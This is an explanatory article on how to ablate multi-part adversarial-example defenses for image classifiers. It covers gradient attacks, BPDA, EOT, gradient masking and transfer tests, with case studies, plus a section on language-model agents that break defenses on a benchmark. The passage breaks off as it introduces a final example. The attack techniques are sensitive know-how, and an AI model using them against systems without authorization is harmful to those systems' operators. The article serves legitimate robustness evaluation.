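# Ablating a multi-part adversarial defense to find which part its robustness depends on

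## Adversarial examples, defenses with several parts, and attacks fitted to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a person may still see a cat in an altered photograph that the classifier labels a truck. Many defenses against such inputs combine several components, such as a step that cleans up the image, a source of random noise, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or an extra term in the training loss. An evaluator ablates such a defense by removing or replacing its components one at a time and attacking the simplified pipeline. This lets the evaluator find which component the reported robustness depends on and then target it.

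In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They sort most defenses into three approaches: adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly; detection, in which a separate classifier rejects inputs that look adversarial; and purification, which tries to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. A designer can combine all three in one defense.

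### Threat models and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. A change $\delta$ to the image succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and $\delta$ lies in $\Delta$, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. The threat model specifies $\Delta$ and what the attacker knows. A very common choice of $\Delta$ limits how much any single colour value can change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image file typically stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each number by at most eight. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, which is hard to see.

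A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its trained weights and how the defense works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that this attacker also knows the distribution of any random values the defense draws when it runs, but not the values themselves.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing that share exactly is generally intractable, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators therefore run a particular attack and report the share of images that the classifier still gets right, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A reported figure of 60% means that the attack failed on 60% of the images, and a better attack may succeed on some or all of them.

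### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on images follow the gradient. The attacker picks a loss function $L$ that is large when the classifier is wrong, computes how $L$ changes with each colour value, and nudges the image accordingly. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

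$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value, and taking its sign keeps only the direction, up or down. The projection $\Pi_{x+\Delta}$ brings the result back into the permitted range around the original image. With $\alpha$ at 1/255, a red value of 120 moves to 121 if raising it raises the loss, and to 119 if lowering it does. After eight steps upwards it reaches 128, and the projection stops it from going higher. Attackers usually run the procedure several times from random points in the range and keep any success.

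PGD's reputation as a strong attack is based on experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD does. Their evidence came from networks trained either normally or on adversarial examples, so it gives little assurance that PGD works as well against a network placed behind a noise source and a detector.

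A static attack is one that the evaluator runs unchanged on every defense. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of two PGD variants with different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack, which queries the model without using gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. But Croce and colleagues kept three kinds of defense off that leaderboard because they had no standard attack that evaluates them reliably: classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers that use randomness, and classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input. Defenses with several components often have at least one of these features, so they call for an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defense.

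### Gradient masking and the two standard repairs

Gradient masking occurs when a defense's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples that exist. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so it misses these examples and makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. Some of the defenses used operations with no usable derivative. Others used randomness, or passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

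One easily checked sign of a faulty attack is that accuracy stays above 0% when there is no limit on how much the attack can change the image. Such an attack can replace the image altogether, so no classifier can be robust to it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one iterative gradient attack on a ResNet-20 network left accuracy at 16% even when every pixel could change by the full 255/255.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is necessary because a component without a useful derivative cuts the attacker off from the gradient of everything behind it. Suppose a preprocessing step $p$ cleans the image before the base classifier receives it, and write $L(z)$ for the loss when the base classifier receives the image $z$. The attacker finds a smooth function $g$ with $g(x) \approx p(x)$ and uses

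$$\nabla_x L(p(x)) \approx J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=p(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The real component $p$ runs forwards, and the stand-in $g$ appears only in the derivative. Many preprocessing steps return roughly the image they received, so the simplest stand-in is $g(x)=x$, for which $J_g$ is the identity matrix and drops out. The attacker then computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a compression defense that had held up against attacks through its own gradients collapsed under BPDA.

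Using the stand-in only on the backward pass matters a lot for ablation. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack never ran the real component and became many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is necessary because the gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next draw. Write $L(x; r)$ for the loss on the image $x$ when the defense draws the random values $r$. The attacker makes $n$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$, computes the gradient for each and takes the mean:

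$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\nabla_x L(x; r_1) + \cdots + \nabla_x L(x; r_n)\Big) \approx \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x; r)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ stands for the average over all the values that $r$ can take, weighted by their probability.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for physical objects, where the viewing angle and light vary between photographs. A classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Random noise inside a defense also varies, from one run to the next, so the same averaging can be used against it.

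### Why the whole is hard to attack

Evaluating defenses remained difficult even with PGD, BPDA and EOT available. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them using only well-known tools, although the designers of nearly all had already tried adaptive attacks. They blamed the method of the earlier evaluations, and thought much of the trouble came from trying to attack a complicated defense with an equally complicated attack.

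Take a defense that consists of a classifier and a detector. The attacker has to fool both, and the obvious course is to add the two aims together:

$$L = L_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda L_{\text{detector}}$$

The PGD update above uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so wherever the two terms pull a colour value in opposite directions, the larger one decides the direction and the smaller has no effect. Which one is larger can change during the attack. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of classification error, is often $10^{-5}$ or less where the classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 where its two leading classes are nearly level. A weight $\lambda$ that balances the terms at the start may therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude a few steps later. One evaluation they re-examined had summed four loss terms with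 a single weight among them. They doubted that any optimizer could satisfy all four, and suspected that the classification term had dominated the others.

Randomness makes a defense even harder to attack. The error in an average of $n$ independent draws shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise in the gradient takes four times as many passes through the defense, and each pass must go through every component. Success also becomes a rate, because the same image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next, which makes it hard to tell which of two attempts was better.

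A complicated attack is also harder to diagnose when it fails. If an attack on a defense with a preprocessing step, a noise source and a detector leaves robust accuracy at 55%, the model may really be that robust. The same figure could also result from a poor stand-in for the preprocessing step, from averaging too few draws, or from a detector loss term that pulled the search away from inputs the classifier would get wrong. When a simple attack fails, there are fewer possible causes to examine, which is the main reason Tramèr and colleagues put simplicity above all their other advice.

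### Targeting a part and attacking the whole

Under that general preference, they list six themes and show in a table which of the thirteen defenses illustrate each one. A defense can illustrate several themes.

| Theme in Tramèr and colleagues | Defenses marked, of 13 |
|---|---|
| T1: attack the full defense, or a function close to it | 7 |
| T2: identify and target important defense parts | 6 |
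| T3: adapt the objective to simplify the attack | 6 |
| T4: make sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
| T5: try different methods of optimizing the loss | 5 |
| T6: use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

Ablation helps with T2, the tactic in which the attacker inspects a defense's components and often finds that the whole defense fails if only one or two of them fail. An attack on those components alone is simpler and easier to optimize, and it can also be stronger. For example, one defense that relies on a generative model had three networks, four scoring terms, heavy randomness and a detection step, but only one of the four terms differed much from class to class.

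The table shows that the tactic helped against several quite different designs, but the count of six is weak evidence of how often it would help against another defense. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They also assigned the marks themselves, after the attacks had worked.

They also did not offer the themes as a recipe. They held that no automated tool could ever evaluate defenses comprehensively, but later work has cast some doubt on that claim. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from reusable building blocks. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defenses. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a pool of language-model agents broke 37% of real-world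 defenses and 87% of the versions that teachers had rewritten as exercises. Those agents date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

T1 and T2 must be compatible, because four of the thirteen defenses are marked with both, but they appear to conflict. Under T1, the attacker should include every component if possible, especially preprocessing, whenever the defense is differentiable from end to end, while under T2 the attacker should concentrate on a few components.

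T1 and T2 are mostly compatible because they concern different things. T1 is mainly about the path of the gradient. A preprocessing step changes the image that the base classifier receives, so an attacker who leaves the step out computes the gradient of a different function. T2 is mainly about the quantity that the attacker tries to increase. A defense may compute a dozen scores to reach its decision, but the attack doesn't need a loss term for each. This reading is supported by T1 itself, which also includes a warning against adding loss terms unless they are necessary.

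Whether to include a component in the attack depends on how it affects the output and the gradient. If it alters the image and has a usable derivative, it belongs in the attack, even if the derivative takes some work to obtain. For example, one preprocessing step based on a Fourier transform was fully differentiable and only had to be implemented in a library that computes gradients. If a component barely affects the decision but ruins the gradient, the attacker should remove it. An extreme case is a layer that computes $\log(\exp(z))$, which mathematically returns $z$ unchanged but can make the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that layer gives the attacker the "function close to" the full defense that T1 allows for, and also follows T2.

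A component is hardest to ablate when it both makes the gradient useless and affects the model's decision. Removing it gives the attacker a clean gradient of a different model, so the attack works only if adversarial examples made for the simplified pipeline transfer to the full defense. Tramèr and colleagues are wary of transfer between separately trained models. They report that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and so cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Transfer can be strong when the simplified model is nearly identical to the original, and they count BPDA as an instance of this. Instead of deleting the component, the attacker does better to keep it in the forward pass and approximate its derivative, or to average over its randomness. An adversarial example counts only if it fools the full defense, whichever components the attacker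 dropped during the search.

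## Listing the parts and deciding what to remove or replace

An ablation starts with a list of the defense's components, which the evaluator should compile from the released code as well as the paper. Papers concentrate on the designers' main idea and may leave out rounding steps, number conversions and wrappers that the attacker's gradient also has to pass through. Tramèr and colleagues often found it more useful to understand what an implementation does than to follow the paper's explanation of why it should work.

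According to its paper, SABRE, a defense that a leading security conference accepted for 2024, cleans the image in a preprocessing step, passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier, and is differentiable throughout. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the evaluation code nevertheless applied BPDA to the preprocessing step, using the identity as the approximation. This replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line of code. Accuracy under attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 it also fell to 0%.

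The designers responded with a new version that rounded the input, to 0 or 1 on MNIST and to one decimal place on CIFAR-10. Their paper had not mentioned rounding, and they told Carlini that it was not an important detail. The rounding code's gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere, so this time he added BPDA. The attack then succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the designers' code, but on only 21% of MNIST images. When he rounded the MNIST images to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded on all of them too. SABRE's remaining robustness on MNIST therefore came from rounding to 0 or 1, which its paper had left out.

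In a third version, a line deep inside the denoising network rounded the network's inputs to eight levels. This made the gradient zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy under attack appeared to be 90%. Carlini disabled the line while he ran the attack, restored it for the final evaluation, and measured 0% accuracy. None of the lines he changed in these three versions corresponds to anything in the paper's description of the defense.

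To make the list, the evaluator can follow one image through the code from file to predicted label and write down every operation that changes a number, including resizing, clipping and rounding. Following the gradient backward through the code is also useful, because a wrapper like SABRE's changes the gradient without changing the prediction. Thresholds and default settings belong on the list as well. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked drew ten random samples per class by default. With so few samples, it misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. The rest of the list comes from the training script and consists of extra loss terms, changes to the training images, and any adversarial examples used in training.

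A defense's published code sometimes will not run. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 papers that described distinct defenses and came with code, but could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. An evaluator who has to rewrite a defense should add every difference from the original to the list of parts, since any of them could change the result.

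### Five ways to take a component out

| Choice | What the evaluator does | Components it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Skips the component entirely | Detectors, redundant layers, processing of the output scores |
| Replace with the identity | Returns the input unchanged, on both passes or only on the backward pass | Preprocessing that returns roughly the image it received |
| Replace with a simple average | Substitutes the mean of the random outputs, or the mean of several models' scores | Added noise, ensembles that vote |
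| Fix the random seed | Uses the same random values on every run | Any random component |
| Retrain without it | Trains a new model that never had the component | Loss terms, adversarial training, altered layers |

If a component takes in an image and returns one of the same size, deleting it is the same as replacing it with the identity on both the forward and backward passes. Deleting a detector means accepting every input. An encoder that turns an image into a list of 500 numbers can't be deleted or replaced with the identity, because the next layer takes those 500 numbers as input.

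If the identity replaces a component only on the backward pass, as in BPDA, the component still runs on the forward pass. This changes the attack but not the defense, so the evaluator should record it separately from a true removal.

Replacing a random component with its average can have quite different effects from fixing its seed. Suppose a layer sets each value to zero with probability 0.95. Its average multiplies every value by 0.05, which gives a smooth function but produces inputs unlike any the classifier was trained on. Fixing the seed keeps the inputs similar to those used in training, but the attacker may find adversarial examples that work only for that one random draw.

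The first four choices in the table suit components that the designers added at test time to a classifier trained without them. Removing these components returns the classifier to the conditions it was trained under. A loss term, however, changes the weights during training, so the evaluator can't switch it off at test time and has to retrain the classifier to ablate it.

Retraining is also the better choice for a test-time component if the designers trained the classifier on its output. Without that component, the classifier may do badly even on clean images, which would make its accuracy under attack hard to compare with that of the full defense. The evaluator should therefore measure clean accuracy for every variant. However, retraining also introduces chance differences between the new model and the old one. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks trained from different starting weights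 can have very different internal representations. Training several copies of each variant shows how much accuracy varies by chance. If the difference between two variants is no larger than that variation, it is weak evidence about the component.

### Accuracy on examples made against another pipeline

A simplified pipeline can serve as a model to test or as a model on which to make adversarial examples, and it helps to have notation that separates these uses. Let $D$ be the set of all components in the full defense, and let $S$ and $T$ be any selections from it. The pipeline $f_S$ contains the base classifier and the components in $S$. Write $a_T(x)$ for the image that an attacker produces from $x$ by attacking the pipeline $f_T$. Over $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the accuracy of pipeline $S$ on examples made against pipeline $T$ is

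$$A(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_S(a_T(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If $S$ includes a detector, an adversarial image that it rejects also counts as a correct answer. If $S$ is random, the evaluator averages over several runs.

$A(S,S)$ is then the result of attacking pipeline $S$ directly, and $A(\varnothing,\varnothing)$ is the result for the base classifier alone. $A(D,T)$ measures whether examples made on a simplified pipeline $T$ transfer to the full defense $D$. For the third version of SABRE, where $R$ is the rounding line, $A(D,D)$ was about 90% and $A(D, D\setminus R)$ was 0%. An attack that uses BPDA counts as an attack on $D$ itself.

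The evaluator can get a tighter upper bound on the full defense's robust accuracy by counting an image as correct only if the full defense classified it correctly under every attack.

### One component at a time, or several together

The ablation that takes the least compute removes one component $i$ at a time and compares $A(D,D)$ with $A(D\setminus i, D\setminus i)$. Another starts from the base classifier and adds one component at a time. With $n$ components, each ablation requires $n+1$ pipelines. Both can give misleading results when components interact.

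A hypothetical defense adds two detectors, P and Q, to an ordinary classifier. Both react to the same trace of an attack, so either one alone would catch the same attacks.

| Detectors present | Robust accuracy (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 60% |
| P only | 60% |
| Q only | 60% |
| Neither | 5% |

The defense collapses when both detectors are removed, but removing only P or only Q changes nothing, so an evaluator who removed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Adding either detector alone gains 55 points, and adding both gains the same 55, so summing the individual gains would give twice the actual gain. An evaluator needs results from all four pipelines (neither detector, P alone, Q alone, and both) to see that the detectors duplicate each other. Testing combinations is standard advice in the field, and Carlini lists it among the recommendations that SABRE's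 evaluation skipped.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, gives one way to share out the credit. The evaluator considers every order in which the components could be removed, notes how much accuracy falls when component $i$ goes, and averages over the orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(R_i) - v(R_i\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

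Here $v(S)$ is short for $A(S,S)$, and $R_i$ is the set of components still present just before $i$ is removed. The invented example has two possible removal orders. If P is removed first, accuracy stays at 60%, so P is credited with 0 points. Removing Q next lowers accuracy from 60% to 5%, so Q is credited with 55 points. The other order swaps these credits, so each detector averages 27.5 points. The two averages sum to 55 points, which is the difference in accuracy between the full defense and the base classifier.

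However, the averages don't show how the detectors interact. Suppose instead that the detectors worked only as a pair, with 60% accuracy for both together and 5% in the other three rows. Each would again get 27.5 points. The interaction term $v(PQ) - v(P) - v(Q) + v(\varnothing)$ distinguishes the two cases. It is $60-60-60+5=-55$ when the detectors overlap and $60-5-5+5=55$ when each works only with the other. An evaluator who reports Shapley values should therefore report the underlying accuracies too. Each accuracy is also only an upper bound on that variant's robustness, so a weak attack on one variant can shift credit from one component to another.

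Adding a component can make a defense less effective. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network whose activation layers keep only the largest values and set the rest to zero. The designers had combined these layers with adversarial training and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy. The attack reduced it to 0.16%, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the layers had made adversarial training less effective. They also attacked a detector that tests how an image's scores change under added noise. It caught 17% of adversarial examples from a simple attack when it used one source of noise, but only 10% when it used ten. With ten sources, the designers had to adjust the detector's thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate constant. An evaluator who removes one of several detectors should likewise reset the thresholds of the others, or the comparison will mix the effect of removing the detector with the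 effect of changing the false-alarm rate.

Each added component doubles the number of combinations, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten. With a long list, the evaluator can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of component orderings, or test only the pairs that seem likely to overlap. Grouping parts that cannot run without each other, such as an encoder and its decoder, into one component also shortens the list.

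### A new attack for every variant

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, retrained and re-attacked each variant of their defense. The defense cuts an image into small overlapping patches and compares each with a dictionary of 500 patterns. The encoder keeps the 50 strongest matches in each patch (top-T selection), discards each match with probability 0.95 (dropout), and reduces the remaining matches that exceed a threshold to little more than a plus or minus sign (quantization). A decoder network converts the result into an image-sized output, which an ordinary classifier labels. Dropout stays on at test time, so the defense is random.

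They removed one encoder step at a time, retrained the decoder and classifier, and adapted three attacks to each variant. The near-full gradient attack differentiates through everything except quantization, for which it uses a smooth approximation. The identity-gradient attack treats the whole encoder and decoder as the identity on the backward pass. The transfer attack creates adversarial examples on related models whose decoders were trained only to reconstruct the original image. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

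| Variant | Clean accuracy | Near-full gradient | Identity gradient | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense | 80.06 | 61.28 | 79.48 | 39.53 |
| Without quantization | 81.68 | 38.48 | 74.05 | 37.95 |
| Without dropout | 76.93 | 76.61 | 76.92 | 34.68 |
| Without top-T selection | 65.72 | 23.35 | 59.80 | 29.95 |
| Complete, with a reconstructing decoder | 80.03 | 65.83 | 30.01 | not given |

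How much a component seems to contribute depends heavily on the attack. The near-full gradient attack barely works on the variant without dropout, lowering its accuracy only from 76.93% to 76.61%, so removing dropout seems to raise robust accuracy by 15 points. The transfer attack lowers the same variant's accuracy to 34.68%, about 5 points below the complete defense. Quantization seems to add 23 points under the near-full gradient attack and less than 2 under the transfer attack. If the evaluator uses the strongest attack on each variant, top-T selection adds the most robust accuracy, 16 points, though removing it also lowers clean accuracy by 14 points.

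Bakiskan and colleagues concluded that every component contributes to robustness. The evidence is good for top-T selection but weak for quantization, where the gap is only 1.58 points. The table gives a single figure for each variant, so a gap that small could easily come from chance differences in training.

Their further experiments also complicate the result for dropout. The complete defense selects 50 matches and discards 95% of them, leaving 2.5 on average. Removing dropout leaves up to 50, which ends the randomness but also lets far more information through. When Bakiskan and colleagues kept only the strongest match and discarded nothing, accuracy under the transfer attack was 39.42%, almost the same as the complete defense's 39.53%. So for this decoder, dropout seems to help mainly by limiting how many matches survive. Randomness did matter with the reconstructing decoder, where accuracy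 under the worst attack was 30.01% with dropout and 19.64% with only a single match kept. Removing a component without readjusting the settings around it can therefore make it seem necessary for an effect that another setting would produce just as well.

They also tried simpler designs that borrowed one idea from the defense. For an ordinary classifier with a blur in front of it, the transfer attack left accuracy at 72.80%, while a direct attack reduced it to 0.00%. The transfer attack was the strongest they had against the complete defense, but it had little effect on this different pipeline. An evaluator therefore can't reuse one set of adversarial examples for every variant, because each $A(S,S)$ needs an attack suited to $S$. Removing the noise source makes averaging over draws unnecessary, and removing a detector also removes its term from the attacker's loss. The step size and number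 of steps may also need to change.

On a single graphics card, Bakiskan and colleagues needed about 2.7 hours to train the decoder and classifier and 3.5 hours to run the attack. They tested the removals only one at a time, so you can't tell from their table whether the effects of two encoder steps overlap. Testing all eight combinations would have required four more variants, or roughly 25 more hours at that rate.

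### Searching for a simplified pipeline automatically

A program can do much of the routine work of trying deletions and stand-ins. Adaptive AutoAttack, the program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, treats a defense as a graph of operations. It can remove any operation whose output has the same dimensions as its input. It can also apply BPDA to an operation, with three possible stand-ins: the identity, a convolution that handles one pixel at a time, and a small two-layer network. The program trains the convolution and the network to imitate the operation they replace.

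The program searches in two stages. First, using one default attack, it tries every place where it could apply BPDA and every layer it could remove. It keeps the simplified pipeline $T$ whose adversarial examples best fool the full defense, which is the $T$ that makes $A(D,T)$ smallest. It then searches for a better attack on that pipeline, choosing from eight basic attacks with different settings and loss functions, and usually combines three of them in sequence. The search took between 40 minutes and about 26 hours per defense on one graphics card.

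The choice of stand-in could matter a lot. The same attack on a defense that recodes each colour value as a row of zeros and ones left accuracy at 18.5% with the identity, 8.9% with the one-pixel convolution and 3.7% with the two-layer network. But the identity worked best for JPEG compression.

Layer removal was most useful on a defense that combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the output scores. The program's developers added both components to two existing classifiers.

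| Classifier | Robust accuracy alone | With the pair, under AutoAttack | With the pair, under Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifier | 5.16% | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Stronger classifier | 60.01% | 60.72% | 60.04% |

The developers added BPDA to AutoAttack for a fair comparison, and AutoAttack then measured a 10-point gain from the pair on the weaker classifier. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the program removed the distorting layer during the attack. On five leading defenses based on adversarial training, the program's results differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 point. Those defenses had changed the training procedure and added little at test time that a program could remove. The program also cannot retrain a model with a loss term removed, because under its threat model the attacker has the finished model but not the training data.

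Three comparisons with attacks that people had built by hand gave mixed results:

| Defense | Attack built by hand | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs | 31.6% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight |
| Layers that keep only the largest values, with adversarial training | 0.16% | 2.31% |
| Detector based on an image's response to noise and small changes | 0% | 3.07% |

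In the middle row, the developers had withheld the kind of attack known to work, and the program found another that worked nearly as well.

These results count against the 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. But people had written all of the program's building blocks, and its developers agreed that automated methods still could not invent a truly new attack. So in 2021 the claim was still plausible for defenses whose weakness the library did not cover. More recent frameworks have larger libraries. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), for example, combines more than 50 attacks with an automatic check for gradient masking.

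### AI agents as attackers

A language-model agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack, so a fixed library doesn't limit it. The benchmark that Carlini and colleagues built gives an agent the code of a defense and 1,000 images to alter, and counts a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The preprint version of Carlini and colleagues divides the work into four steps and reports how far each model got. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models on real-world code:

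| Step | Real-world defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense as a function from image to class scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full iterative attack | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began. The agent failed on twenty defenses at the first step, most often because it couldn't convert their complicated code for altering the image into operations on arrays of numbers. At the next step, it almost always failed because a non-differentiable component had no obvious replacement. In one case it wrote its own derivative, which returned the sum of the input pixels and gave the attack no useful direction. So the agent was weakest at finding components and choosing replacements, which an ablation also requires. Giving it the paper didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, because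 it tended to get stuck before the paper's description could help.

No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Models did much better on defenses simplified into exercises. In the conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, broke 79% of the exercise-style defenses and 30% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise-style defenses but only 13% of the real ones.

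Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defenses, so a successful attack on this benchmark does not prove that the original design fails. The images that fool a defense also don't identify the component responsible. An evaluator who uses an agent for ablation should therefore ask it to save every simplified pipeline it attacked, along with the full defense's accuracy on the resulting images.

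*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that the best way to break most image defenses was for a person to write and run attack code, whereas human experts still routinely broke language-model defenses by trial and error after automated attacks had failed. A few months later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The developers of Adaptive AutoAttack had thought this kind of invention was out of reach.

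## Deciding whether a part adds robustness or only obstructs the attack

Removing a component can lower accuracy under attack for two reasons. The component may have made the classifier robust, so that fewer adversarial examples existed while it was in place. Or it may have masked the gradients, so that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed all along. Both cases look the same in an ablation table, but masking gives no protection once an attacker finds a way around it.

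### Splitting the fall in accuracy

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. Obscurity is high when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

The same idea works for accuracy. Let $R(S)$ be the true robust accuracy of pipeline $S$, for which the measured figure $A(S,S)$ is an upper bound. Write $G(S) = A(S,S) - R(S)$ for the gap. Removing component $i$ then changes the measured accuracy by

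$$A(D,D) - A(D\setminus i, D\setminus i) = \big[R(D) - R(D\setminus i)\big] + \big[G(D) - G(D\setminus i)\big]$$

The bracket with $R$ is the robustness that the component adds, and the bracket with $G$ is the extra obstruction. An ablation that directly attacks each pipeline measures only their sum. If the result falls by 40 points when the component is removed, the component could have added 40 points of robustness, or no robustness and 40 points of obstruction. It could even have reduced robustness by 10 points while adding 50 points of obstruction.

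Obstructing the attack can account for nearly all of a defense's reported robustness. When Uesato and colleagues re-attacked a defense that passes images through a denoising network, its accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. PixelDefend, which adjusts each image to look more like the training data, fell from 75% to below 10%, and a defense based on random changes to the input fell from 36% to below 1%.

### Running the simplified pipeline's examples on the full defense

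To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator builds a simplified pipeline $T$ that omits the suspect component or replaces it with one that is easier to attack. The evaluator attacks $T$ until its accuracy is low, then runs the resulting images, unchanged, through the full defense $D$. The result is $A(D,T)$.

If $A(D,T)$ is low, the earlier figure was wrong. The images are within the permitted range and the full defense misclassifies them, so they count as successful attacks even though the attacker found them on another pipeline. The gap $G(D)$ is at least $A(D,D) - A(D,T)$. The table lists the possible outcomes when a direct attack leaves the full defense's accuracy high.

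| Simplified pipeline under attack, $A(T,T)$ | Full defense on the same images, $A(D,T)$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The earlier robust accuracy was too high, and the component was obstructing the attack |
| Low | Clearly lower than $A(D,D)$, but not low | The earlier figure was too high by at least the difference; the rest is undecided |
| Low | High | Undecided: the component may add robustness, or $T$ may be too different from $D$ |
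| High | High | The component was not the only obstacle: another one may mask gradients, or the classifier may be robust without it |

The component may obstruct the attack and also add a few points of real robustness, so successful transfer doesn't prove that it is useless. To measure any real gain, the evaluator has to compare the full defense with the simplified pipeline under the best attack available for each.

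Failed transfer is easy to misread. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, blends each input with other images before classifying it. The blend is 60% input and 40% another image, chosen at random from those with a different predicted label. The defense makes 15 such blends and averages the classifier's scores. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

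| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct attack on the base classifier | 42.5% |
| Attack that ignores the blending, run on the full defense | 63.4% |
| The designers' adaptive attack on the full defense | about 57% |
| PGD through the blending step, on the full defense | 43.9% |

The bottom row shows that blending adds at most 1.4 points, although the top two rows alone would suggest 21. Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60% of its size and moves the image far from the point where the attack computed its gradient. The base classifier alone was therefore a poor guide to the full defense, even though both used the same weights.

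The designers' adaptive attack did only a little better because it made several complete adversarial examples with a weak attack and then averaged the images. Tramèr and colleagues instead backpropagated through all the blends at each step, drawing new images every time.

Uesato and colleagues warned in 2018 that if a defense transforms the image before classifying it, adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier may fail only because the defended one has different weaknesses. One model they tested lost almost no accuracy to examples transferred from another model, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

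### The three components of Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives a fuller example, because they ablated it and other researchers then ran the transfer test. The defense combines three components.

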